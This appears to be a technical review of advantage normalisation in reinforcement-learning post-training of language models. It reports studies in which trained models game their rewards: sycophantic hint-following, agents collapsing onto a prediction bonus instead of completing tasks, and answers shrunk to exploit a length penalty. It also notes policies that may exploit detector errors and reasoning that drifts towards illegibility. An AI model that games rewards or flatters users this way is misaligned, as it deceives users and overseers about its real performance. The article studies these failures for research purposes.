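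The theorem is of little use for problems that the policy almost never solves. The gradient $\nabla_\theta p$ equals $p$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over correct responses, so it vanishes as $p$ approaches zero. When $p$ is near zero, the penalties move probability from the sampled wrong answers mostly to other wrong answers. The fixed reference also gives prompts the same relative weights as centring, because the two average updates differ only by a constant factor.

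With four responses per group, the fixed reference beat the group-mean method on all seven random seeds, but by varying amounts. Its accuracy ranged from 64.6% to 90.1%, while the group-mean method stayed between 26.5% and 30.6%. With eight responses per group, the averages were much closer, but every run with the fixed reference still beat every run of the group-mean method.

### Is the group-relative advantage biased?

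Yang and colleagues conclude from the bias in mixed groups, described earlier, that the model learns too little from hard prompts and too much from easy ones. This does not follow for plain centring, because including the silent groups, where every advantage is zero, cancels the distortion. For example, with a pass rate of 10% and groups of eight, a wrong response in a mixed group receives an average advantage of −0.17, although its reward is only 0.1 below the policy's average. But a wrong response has a 52% chance of being in a mixed group and otherwise receives zero, so its overall average advantage is −0.0875, the usual 7/8 of the correct value.

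History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting keeps a running estimate of the policy's accuracy across batches and compares each group's pass rate with it. When the pass rate is below the estimate, the method enlarges the advantages of correct responses and shrinks the penalties for wrong ones. When the pass rate is above the estimate, it does the reverse. For example, if the estimate is 50% and one response in eight is correct, the method multiplies that response's advantage by 1.45 and the penalties of the other seven by 0.69, apart from a constant factor.

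Yang and colleagues added the method to GRPO and two related algorithms on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose in all nine combinations, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. With GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, it rose from 46.5% to 48.7%. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed threshold gave 47.8% to 48.1%. On MATH-500, the improvement was concentrated in the hardest problems. These results show that the new weights help, but not that they help by removing a bias. The method also gives more weight to whichever outcome is unusual for a prompt, and that alone could explain the gain.

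### Training on the logarithm of the pass rate

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* changes the weights deliberately. The method, MaxRL, starts from a series for the logarithm of the pass rate:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Each $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail, or one minus pass@$k$. Taking the gradient gives

$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

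Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, the gradient of the pass rate $p$. The later terms matter most for hard prompts. The $k$-th term is $(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla_\theta p$, so at a pass rate of 50% the weights are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which sum to 2. At 1%, each weight is only 1% smaller than the one before, and they sum to 100.

A trainer cannot estimate infinitely many terms from a few samples, but averaging $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the correct responses in a group estimates the first $G$ terms without bias. The practical version, which uses the mean-scaled advantage and skips groups with no correct response, estimates the first $G-1$. Its weight on a prompt is

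$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}{p}$$

This factor is 1 for groups of two, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and approaches $1/p$ for very large groups. Sampling more responses therefore brings the objective closer to $\log p$, whereas under centring it only reduces noise. Implementing the method requires changing one line of existing code.

The first test used image classification, where ordinary supervised training can maximise the log-probability directly. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched supervised training on ImageNet, while REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low initial pass rate. In a second test, a small model learned to navigate mazes, with a million different ones available for training. MaxRL with four attempts per maze beat RLOO with 128, and with 16 attempts it beat GRPO with 128.

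MaxRL's gains can take time to appear. When a 360-million-parameter model was trained repeatedly on the same GSM8K problems, its accuracy peaked after about 10 passes through the data under RLOO and GRPO. Under MaxRL, it improved more slowly at first, but overtook both at around 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

The largest experiment trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using 16 responses per problem and 1,000 steps. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy on a single attempt. Its advantage was greater when the model could try repeatedly and a perfect verifier selected a correct answer. The GRPO models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts to reach the same success rate, and the paper's headline figure of up to 20 times greater test-time efficiency comes from this range. This saving applies to tasks such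 as programming with reliable tests. A user who receives one answer and cannot check it would see only the smaller gain in single-attempt accuracy.

### A difficulty bias or an adaptive step size

Spread scaling gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts. Liu, Chen and colleagues called this a difficulty bias when they proposed Dr. GRPO. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the spread as an adaptive step size.

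Ge and colleagues base their argument on curvature, which measures how quickly a gradient changes as the parameters move. The higher the curvature, the shorter a step must be to avoid overshooting. For a simplified policy with one correct answer per prompt, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's pass rate is at most proportional to $p(1-p)$. This would suggest dividing the step by $p(1-p)$, but curvature can increase during the step. Over a suitable neighbourhood, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

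They then compare upper bounds on how slowly training converges. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the bound by

$$C=2.5\times\text{average standard deviation}$$

with the average taken over prompts and training steps. The bound improves if the average is below 0.4, which is the standard deviation at a pass rate of 20% or 80%. If every prompt stayed at 50%, $C$ would be 1.25 and the bound would get worse. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, $C$ ended at 0.47. A better upper bound makes faster training plausible but does not prove it.

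The proof also assumes that gradients for different prompts are orthogonal, so that improving performance on one prompt has no effect on the others. This assumption removes most of the dispute, because a larger weight on one prompt then only lengthens the step on that prompt. If prompts compete, the weights also help decide which of them improve. Ge and colleagues found that gradients were nearly orthogonal at the start of training but became increasingly coupled.

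Their second algorithm, IS-GRPO, has a guarantee that does not need this assumption, so it holds even when prompts interfere with one another. IS-GRPO selects prompts in proportion to their standard deviation and then divides each update by that standard deviation. On average the two operations cancel, so IS-GRPO maximises the average pass rate, as centring does, and does not have the difficulty bias.

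Ge and colleagues also tested ordinary spread scaling. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K, spread scaling made no difference for the first 100 steps, when the prompts that produced updates had similar pass rates. By step 300, training accuracy was higher than with centring, by about 3 points on easier problems and about 7 points on harder ones. The gap later narrowed but did not close. Spread scaling also beat division by one standard deviation for the whole batch, so the gain depended on treating prompts differently. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the final results of all three methods differed by no more than the normal variation between runs.

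### When the division helps

Rewards other than 0 or 1 complicate the choice. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-Based Memory* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict a car's path over the next 6.4 seconds. The reward falls by 0.2 for every metre of average distance from a human driver's path, down to a minimum of −1. In some scenes the sampled paths differ by only 0.1 metres, which changes the reward by 0.02, while in others the rewards differ by a full point. Without the division, scenes with large reward differences would dominate training.

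In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) train models on writing and instruction following with rewards from 0 to 1 that combine a language model's judgments with automatic checks. They subtract the group mean from each reward and multiply the result by 6, instead of dividing it by the group's standard deviation, because dividing by a small standard deviation would make the updates unstable. Multiplying by 6 is equivalent to dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.17 in every group.

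In a third case, *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to write program-verification problems and solve them. If one solution in eight is correct, its advantage is 7 when scaled by the mean reward and about 2.6 when scaled by the standard deviation.

| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 1.5-billion-parameter model (Ge and colleagues) | spread scaling or centring | spread scaling better by about 3 to 7 points at step 300 |
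| Mostly solved mathematics, 7-billion-parameter model (Ge and colleagues) | spread scaling or centring | no clear difference |
| Driving (Yan and colleagues) | spread scaling, a constant factor or centring | average error of 1.87, 1.91 and 1.95 metres |
| Writing and instruction following (Weng and colleagues) | with or without the division | better without, by their account |
| Program verification (Yang) | mean scaling or spread scaling | no large or consistent difference in early, uncontrolled runs |

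In an exception to the driving result, the error for the best of six predicted paths was slightly higher with spread scaling (0.951 metres) than with centring (0.942 metres).

The driving and writing results do not necessarily conflict. In driving, the reward measures distance from a known path, so even a difference of 0.1 metres between two attempts is real. Dividing by a small standard deviation helps the model learn from that difference. A language model's judgment of essays is less precise, and a small difference between two essays' scores may be mostly noise. Dividing by the standard deviation still gives a group of essays with nearly equal scores as much weight as a group with a clear winner.

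## How traits spread when they accompany reward

When two essays are about equally good, the small difference between their scores may come from something other than quality, such as a warmer tone. If a reward model scores warm essays slightly higher across many prompts, the policy becomes warmer, even though nobody decided to reward warmth. A trait is any property of a response that someone could score with a number, such as warmth, length, format or flattery.

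OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to be higher for responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for other responses to the same problem. The habit also spread beyond the personality. As creature words became more common in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

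### The Price equation

George Price published an equation in 1970 for how selection changes the average of a trait. Give each response a trait score $s_i$, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it does not. If a training step changes the response's probability from $\pi_i$ to $\pi'_i$, its relative fitness is $w_i=\pi'_i/\pi_i$. Relative fitness averages 1, because the probabilities sum to one both before and after the step. The change in the trait's average is therefore

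$$\Delta\bar s \;=\; \sum_i \pi'_i s_i-\sum_i \pi_i s_i \;=\; \sum_i \pi_i\,(w_i-1)\,s_i \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}(w,s)$$

The average value of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. If flattering responses go from 40% to 44% of the policy's output, their relative fitness is 1.1, that of the other responses is about 0.93, and the covariance is 0.04, which equals the increase in the flattering share.

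Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, stresses that the Price equation only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. It therefore holds for any training method but does not explain why some responses became more likely.

The full equation has a second term, $\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta s]$, for trait scores that change during the step. Biologists call this term transmission and call the covariance term selection. Transmission is zero for traits of the text, because a flattering text is just as flattering whichever version of the model produced it. It can matter for traits measured in a model's internal activity.

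### What normalisation does to the push

After a small natural-gradient step of size $\eta$, a response's relative fitness is about $1+\eta(A_i-\bar A)$, so the trait's average changes by about $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,s)$. A covariance equals a correlation times two standard deviations. In very large groups, this gives

$$\text{centring: } \Delta\bar s\approx\eta\,\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_s \qquad\qquad \text{spread scaling: } \Delta\bar s\approx\eta\,\rho\,\sigma_s$$

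where $\rho$ is the correlation between trait and reward among responses to the prompt, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward, and $\sigma_s$ is that of the trait. With centring, a trait spreads slowly if the reward hardly varies. Spread scaling removes that factor, so only the correlation and the variety in the trait itself matter.

Suppose all the answers to a prompt are equally good, half of them flatter the user, and the reward model scores the flattering ones 0.02 higher. The standard deviation is then 0.01 for the reward and 0.5 for flattery, and the correlation between them is 1. Per unit of step size, the push towards flattery is 0.005 with centring and 0.5 with spread scaling, or 100 times as strong. Under the replicator equation, flattery grows from 50% to 90% of responses in about 110 units of time with centring and about 0.93 with spread scaling. These times would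 be different with ordinary gradient updates, but dividing by 0.01 would still multiply the group's whole update by 100.

The example is extreme because flattery is the only thing that affects the score. The next table adds differences in quality unrelated to flattery.

| Standard deviation of reward from quality | Correlation of flattery with reward | Push with centring | Push with spread scaling |
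|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Spread scaling therefore magnifies a slight preference mainly on prompts where the responses hardly differ in anything else that the reward model scores.

Verifiers limit the effect, because with 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, the division makes an update at most about three times as large. Graded rewards have no such limit. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* tests one version of the reward that is the share of surveyed people who named the recommended item. An item that one person in 40 named can receive the same advantage as one that all 40 named, though the paper calls this a worst case. Magnified differences can also make training fail altogether, as *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports for agents that rarely succeed.

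Dividing by the standard deviation can reverse the direction in which a trait moves, because the reward varies more on some prompts than on others. If it varied equally on every prompt, the division would have the same effect as a higher learning rate. Suppose nine prompts in ten are like the original flattery example. On the tenth, flattering the user means accepting a mistake, so the correlation is −0.5 and the reward has a standard deviation of 1. The average push on flattery is −0.02 with centring and +0.43 with spread scaling. With centring, the tenth prompt outweighs the other nine because its reward varies much more, whereas spread scaling gives each prompt's correlation the same weight.

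### When reward models favour agreement

Whether reward models score agreement above correction depends on the prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or wrongly challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

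They then sampled several ordinary responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more responses made the chosen one more likely to agree with the user on questions where the measured reward gap favoured agreement, and less likely on the rest.

Their theory covers fine-tuning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. If the penalty is strong, the total change in a trait is about its covariance with reward in the original policy, divided by $\beta$. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the change is proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the trait's original share, so a policy that almost never agrees with mistakes changes little. If the penalty is weak, the highest rewards matter most, so a few flattering responses with extremely high scores can make flattery spread even if flattering responses score lower on average.

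### Causes, companions and drift

A trait can become more common because it causes reward, because it accompanies something that does, or by chance. One can distinguish the first two by changing only the trait in a response. If the reward changes, the trait causes reward. If the reward stays the same but responses with the trait usually score higher, the trait accompanies reward. A trait that changes by chance has no systematic relation to reward, so it should become more common in some training runs and less common in others.

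*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives an example from animal breeding of traits that accompany the one being selected. Starting in 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

The Price equation does not distinguish traits that raise fitness from traits that merely accompany them, because both covary with fitness. OpenAI's audit has the same limitation, since it compared different responses to the same problem. The creature words may have raised the score themselves, or they may have appeared in responses that scored higher because they were more playful in other ways. Scoring the same response with and without the words would help to separate the two explanations.

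### Experiments on trait hitchhiking

Soubki and colleagues call the rise or fall of a trait that the reward does not explicitly target "trait hitchhiking". Their toy model has 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each, all equally likely at first. Every response has a hidden quality, drawn from a normal distribution, which determines its chance of earning a reward of 1. Each response also has or lacks a trait that is not used to compute the reward. One setting controls how strongly the trait correlates with quality, and another controls how common the trait is.

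They trained this policy for 2,000 steps with groups of eight. The trait became more common when it accompanied high quality and less common when it accompanied low quality. Adding up the covariances reproduced the trait's path exactly, as it must, because the model is small enough to calculate every probability. Real language models allow only estimates from samples, so the accuracy of those estimates matters more. With at least 64 samples per step, the estimated total change was within 0.0052 of the true one.

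The first language-model experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each training prompt included a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Soubki and colleagues varied how often the hints were right and ran each setting three times for 100 updates. To measure sycophancy, they showed the model 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints, and recorded how much its answers followed the hint when it changed.

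Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Models trained without hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, ended up with almost no tendency to follow wrong hints. The summed covariances were within 0.033 of the measured change in every setting.

Following hints is closer to a cause of reward than to a trait that accompanies it, even though the reward isn't defined in terms of hints. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, while one that copies a hint can be right 50% or 90% of the time. The models learned a strategy that worked in training and failed when the hints were wrong. The toy model is a clearer example of a trait that only accompanies reward.

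In the second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base for 20 updates on GSM8K. They measured traits with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They tracked 15 of its 32,768 features: the five most positively correlated with correct answers (about 0.26), the five most negatively correlated (about −0.38), and five with almost no correlation. To keep the trait scores fixed, they trained only layers above the one they were measuring.

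The positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, mostly within the first five updates. The other features stayed near their starting levels. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 across individual updates. When every layer could change, transmission became important for some features, averaging 55% of the size of the observed change for the positively correlated features but only 2% for the negatively correlated ones. One feature became less active overall even though selection was increasing it, because the model's internal response to the same text had changed.

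These results confirm that the accounting works, but it does not predict how training will go, because relative fitness can only be calculated after the policy is updated, and a trait's correlation with reward can change as training continues. The paper does not compare forms of normalisation. Every experiment used spread scaling with 0/1 rewards, which cannot produce a hundredfold difference, so the flattery calculation remains untested.

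Soubki and colleagues propose tracking unwanted traits throughout training, not only in the finished model, and subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r-\lambda s$$

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such penalty that stops agreement with mistakes from rising above its original level. Neither group tested its penalty in training. Both penalties need a reliable detector for the trait, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

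Spread scaling also makes training sensitive to small changes in the penalty. In the original flattery example, a penalty of 0.02 makes all the rewards equal. A penalty of 0.03 makes flattering answers score 0.01 lower than the others, and spread scaling then pushes against flattery with the full strength of 0.5. With centring, the push against flattery would be 0.0025.

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex.

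### One format takes over

The format of a solution can affect whether a model gets the answer right, and training tends to settle on a single format. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch, so they knew which formats the pretraining data contained. One dataset, TinyGSM, contains solutions written as Python functions. OpenMathInstruct1 uses code in a different layout, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. After pretraining, the team trained the models on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, mainly using PPO.

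One format usually took over within the first pass through the training questions. In most runs it was the format with the highest accuracy after pretraining, even if it was not the most common. For example, a 150-million-parameter model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but switched almost entirely to TinyGSM.

When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model switched to the OpenMathInstruct1 format during fine-tuning and its overall accuracy fell. That format and TinyGSM had begun with similar shares of the model's outputs, and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate. A model with one billion parameters also switched to a format that was less accurate at first, in this case ordinary language, which was its rarest format. But it ended up more accurate than the smaller model trained on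 the same data.

Initial accuracy therefore does not reliably predict which format will become dominant, possibly because accuracy within each format changes during training. A format that improves quickly can overtake one that started out more accurate, and ordinary gradients then favour it further as it becomes common.

In both OpenMathInstruct1 experiments, the same format came to dominate under GRPO as under PPO, so the takeover does not depend on comparing responses within a group. GRPO was less stable, though, and accuracy often collapsed briefly before recovering. With PPO, a stronger KL penalty kept some solutions in ordinary language.

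Training also changed details that could not affect correctness. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM came to use one style of quotation mark around the description at the start of each function. That style must have spread either because it accompanied reward or by random drift.

### Language under no reward pressure

A trait unrelated to reward can still become more or less common, because in a small group it will correlate with reward by chance. This resembles drift in genetic algorithms. With spread scaling and groups of eight, the push from one group averages zero but has a typical size of 0.35 times the trait's standard deviation. These random pushes partly cancel over many groups, so the steady push from a true correlation eventually outweighs them. The steady push matches the accumulated random push after about 13 groups if the true correlation is 0.1, and after about 1,250 groups if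 it is 0.01.

The wording of a model's reasoning can drift when a verifier checks only the final answer. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define language drift as the KL divergence of the policy from human language. They prove that training with a verifier sets no upper limit on this divergence, whereas supervised training on example solutions does. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a policy can reach.

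These theorems concern what can happen, and their measure of drift covers more than strange language. It grows without limit as the policy's probability of producing even one text that people might write falls to zero, so a policy that always gave the same clear answer would also have drifted very far. The proof of the second theorem uses a policy that always gives the best answer. The theorems therefore do not show that high rewards require unreadable reasoning.

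Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on GSM8K, five times with a verifier and five times on example solutions. To measure legibility, they showed other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and had them guess the final answer. Each legibility score is the area under a curve that runs from 0% to 90% of the reasoning shown. The table shows the score of the models trained with a verifier minus that of the models trained on example solutions.

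| Model | Accuracy before training, counting first or last answers | Accuracy after training with a verifier | Legibility to other models | Legibility to other runs of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Llama's and Gemma's outputs became harder to follow than those of their supervised counterparts, and the gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour. This explanation is plausible but not established as a general rule, because they tested only three models on one dataset. The supervised models also learned from clear example solutions,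 which may account for part of the gap.

Reasoning from one run was less legible to other runs, which suggests that the runs drifted in different directions, as expected if the drift were random. But less explicit reasoning would also be harder for any reader to follow, including another run of the same model. Some strange language may also help to earn reward. Sullivan and Koller cite an earlier study in which removing illegible passages from the reasoning of frontier models considerably reduced their performance, so at least some of the odd wording in those models probably helped to earn reward rather than arising from drift.

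## When nearly equal scores are magnified

Weng and colleagues use two groups of three responses to show why they avoid dividing by the standard deviation. One group has rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the other has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Their standard deviations are about 0.41 and 0.041, so the division gives both groups the same advantages of about −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If they only subtracted the mean, the second group's advantages would be a tenth as large as the first's.

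The division does harm when the small differences come from noise or from a quirk in the reward, as in the earlier flattery example. Noise can reverse the sign of a response's advantage, which happened 18.6% of the time when Weng and colleagues had a language model score the same responses ten times.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, dropping the division helped only later in training. This timing fits the study's observation that responses to the same prompt become more alike in overall quality as training proceeds, but the study compared only one run with the division and one without.

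### Illusory advantage in image generation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the effect "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, using groups of eight images per prompt. Two reward models, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward, scored each image separately and gave similar images nearly identical scores.

The scores rose throughout training while the images got worse. With UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, they became oversaturated, and quality collapsed around step 160. The earlier failure with HPSv2 is consistent with magnification, because its scores varied less within groups, but two reward models can differ in many other ways. Automatic measures detected only part of the damage, and the model trained on HPSv2 still beat the untrained model on three measures of image quality that were not used in training.

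As a remedy, Wang and colleagues used a model that compares two images at a time, and used each image's share of wins within its group as the reward. They also tried turning UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates. The table gives results on two tests of how well images match their prompts.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 |
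| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from pairwise comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they vary more within a group than scores do. But their method still divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. With eight images and no ties, the win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7, and the advantages run from −1.53 to +1.53 whether the images are nearly identical or very different.

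A better explanation for most of the gain is that the pairwise model orders similar images more accurately. On UniGenBench, turning the old scores into win rates added 0.7 points, and switching to the pairwise model added another 5.1. Win rates made from the old scores also greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, which better accuracy cannot explain because the scores came from the old model. One possible reason is that win rates limit the influence of extreme scores.

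Training also tolerates some errors in the comparisons. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparison results at random, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.9. Comparing all 28 pairs in a group of eight raised the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step.

### A bonus for accurate predictions

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* describes a much more severe failure. The study has 74 preregistered arms, or training set-ups whose predicted results were recorded before the runs finished. Most use ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent carries out household tasks in up to 50 steps. Success earns a reward of 10 and failure 0.

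Agents that rarely succeed get little feedback from such a reward, so developers often add a bonus for something easier. Here, the model predicts features of its next observation at every step, such as its location and whether certain objects are visible. A program then scores the prediction from 0 to 1. If $\Phi_t$ is the score at step $t$, the bonus is

$$\lambda(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})$$

with the coefficient $\lambda$ normally set to 0.1. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate scores cancel and the bonuses add up to $\lambda$ times the last score minus the first. The total can never exceed 0.1, which is a hundredth of the reward for success.

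Despite this limit, the bonus destroyed the agents' ability to do the task. The success rates below come from a final test on 140 games.

| Model | Success without the bonus | Success with the bonus | Training step at which success first hit zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.9% | 0% | 30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 0.7% | 85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.0% | 0% | 65 |

By the end, the agents predicted every observation correctly, used all 50 steps and completed almost no tasks. The study's title refers to an old puzzle: if living things try to minimise surprise, as some theories hold, why don't they stay in a dark room?

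The preregistered prediction that the largest model would hold out longest was wrong. A larger model learns the task faster, but it also learns faster how to make its observations predictable.

### Why the coefficient cancels

Suppose that every attempt in a group fails. Let $s_i$ be the total change in prediction score during attempt $i$, so that its reward is $\lambda s_i$. If $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of these totals, spread scaling gives

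$$A_i=\frac{\lambda s_i-\lambda\bar s}{\lambda\,\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

When a group contains a success, the reward of 10 dominates the standard deviation and keeps the bonus small. In a group of failures, the bonus may be the only difference between attempts. Its coefficient then cancels out, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number has no effect under spread scaling. If one of four attempts succeeds and earns 10 while the others earn nothing, its advantage is +1.73. If all four fail and one earns a bonus of 0.1, its advantage is also +1.73. Without the bonus, every advantage in the second group would be zero.

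The full reward also includes a penalty $p_i$ for invalid actions, so the advantage in a group of failures is

$$A_i=\frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)-(p_i-\bar p)}{\mathrm{std}(\lambda s-p)}$$

The coefficient cancels only if the bonus causes most of the spread. If the penalties cause most of it, the bonus has little influence, and reducing $\lambda$ weakens it further.

The training software normalises the rewards of individual steps rather than whole attempts, so four attempts of 50 steps each give a pool of 200 values. The cap on the total bonus does not stop small differences from being magnified, because the bonuses can vary widely from step to step even if they add up to almost nothing. A single value can also lie many more standard deviations from the mean in a pool of 200 than in a group of four. The largest advantages in groups of failures were between 5 and 9, compared with about 0.1 without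 spread scaling.

A sweep over coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 confirmed the cancellation. The largest advantages were about 7 at 0.01 and 0.1 and 9 at 0.03, with no trend. The success rate ended at 1% or less in all three runs.

The failure is self-reinforcing. Predictions are easiest to get right in familiar situations, so the bonus draws the agent towards those situations and away from the task. More groups then fail completely, which increases the bonus's influence on training. In the run with groups of eight, the share of groups that failed completely reached 100% and stayed there.

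### What prevented the collapse

The strongest evidence that spread scaling is responsible comes from removing it and changing nothing else. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's results on the same 140 games, with one run per row.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Spread scaling, no bonus | 42.9% |
| Spread scaling with the bonus | 0.7% |
| Spread scaling with the bonus, leaving out groups that fail completely | 40.7% |
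| Centring with the bonus | 52.9% |
| Centring, no bonus | 57.9% |

Centring prevented the collapse, but the bonus did not improve the result. Single runs with the bonus under PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ also avoided collapse. A run with GiGPO, another group-based method that divides by the standard deviation within each group, collapsed.

These changes must come early. When the switch to centring came 70 steps after a collapse, success stayed at zero in all 11 later checks. Gradually reducing $\lambda$ to zero worked only if the reduction finished while the agent was still improving. With a slower schedule, success began to fall when $\lambda$ was about 0.07, as expected if the coefficient hardly matters.

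The problem also occurs in groups where not every attempt fails, because the bonus can cause most of the spread when attempts receive similar task scores. On the smaller version of WebShop, a simulated online store that gives partial credit, the bonus with spread scaling reduced success from 60.4% to 1.0%, while centring with the bonus reached 59.4%.

Some collapses have another cause. A model can also learn to make accurate predictions through supervised training alongside reinforcement learning, rather than through a reward. This did not harm the 4-billion-parameter model, and shuffled or random text worked at least as well as the true observations. But with the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs on the true observations fell to zero success. Supervised training does not use advantages, so spread scaling cannot have magnified this signal.

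### Which bonuses are dangerous

The study proposes judging a bonus by its variance rather than its average size. Under spread scaling, a bonus is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups while it causes most of the spread in rewards. A bonus that every attempt soon earns in full contributes nothing to the advantages.

Four further experiments test this idea:

- **Reported confidence.** The agents quickly earned this bonus on every attempt, so it stopped varying. Training did not collapse, as the criterion predicts, although final success was 38.6%.
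- **Improvement in prediction accuracy.** This bonus should have faded once the predictions were good, but accuracy stopped improving too soon and the bonus kept varying. Success fell to 32.1% without collapsing.
- **Recall questions.** The bonus kept varying, but success was 44.3%, about the same as without a bonus. The criterion gave a false alarm.
- **Random bonuses.** These varied as much as the original bonus, but the agent could not influence them. Success during training averaged 23.4%, about 26 points below normal, but never locked at zero.

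The last result suggests that collapse also requires a bonus that the policy can learn to obtain. Even then, collapse isn't certain, because the agents could influence the improvement and recall bonuses and neither caused one. The criterion is therefore better at ruling out collapse than at predicting it. It was also partly shaped by these results. An earlier version depended only on whether the bonus varied at the end of learning, and the improvement bonus would have counted as safe under it. The bonus's share of the spread was not recorded, so the evidence for the criterion is weaker than the evidence from removing spread scaling.

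### Filters that let failed groups through

Leaving out groups that fail completely is a reliable safeguard only if the filter recognises them correctly. The DAPO recipe, which replaces groups that give no training signal with new samples, checks whether all answers in a group are equally correct. The training library verl also lets users check whether the answers' total rewards are equal. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) shows that the total-reward check fails when the reward includes anything besides correctness.

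Yu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a penalty for length:

$$r=\text{correct (0 or 1)}-0.3\times\min(\text{characters}/512,\,1)$$

Under this reward, a correct answer earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0, so a wrong answer never earns more than a correct one. But wrong answers of different lengths earn different rewards. A group of only wrong answers therefore passes a filter on total reward, and spread scaling gives the shortest a large positive advantage. Yu calls these "phantom advantages".

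The model started at about 71.5% accuracy. The table shows its accuracy after 40 training steps, averaged over four runs for spread scaling and taken from a single run for centring.

| Groups left out | Spread scaling | Centring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% |
| Those with equal total rewards | 4.0% | 74.7% |
| Those with equal correctness | 75.4% | 73.8% |

In the failed runs, answers shrank to 3–18 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. For a typical group of wrong answers, Yu calculates advantages of up to about 1.4 with spread scaling and 0.12 with centring. In a group with both right and wrong answers, centring gives advantages of around 0.7, so correctness still matters much more than length.

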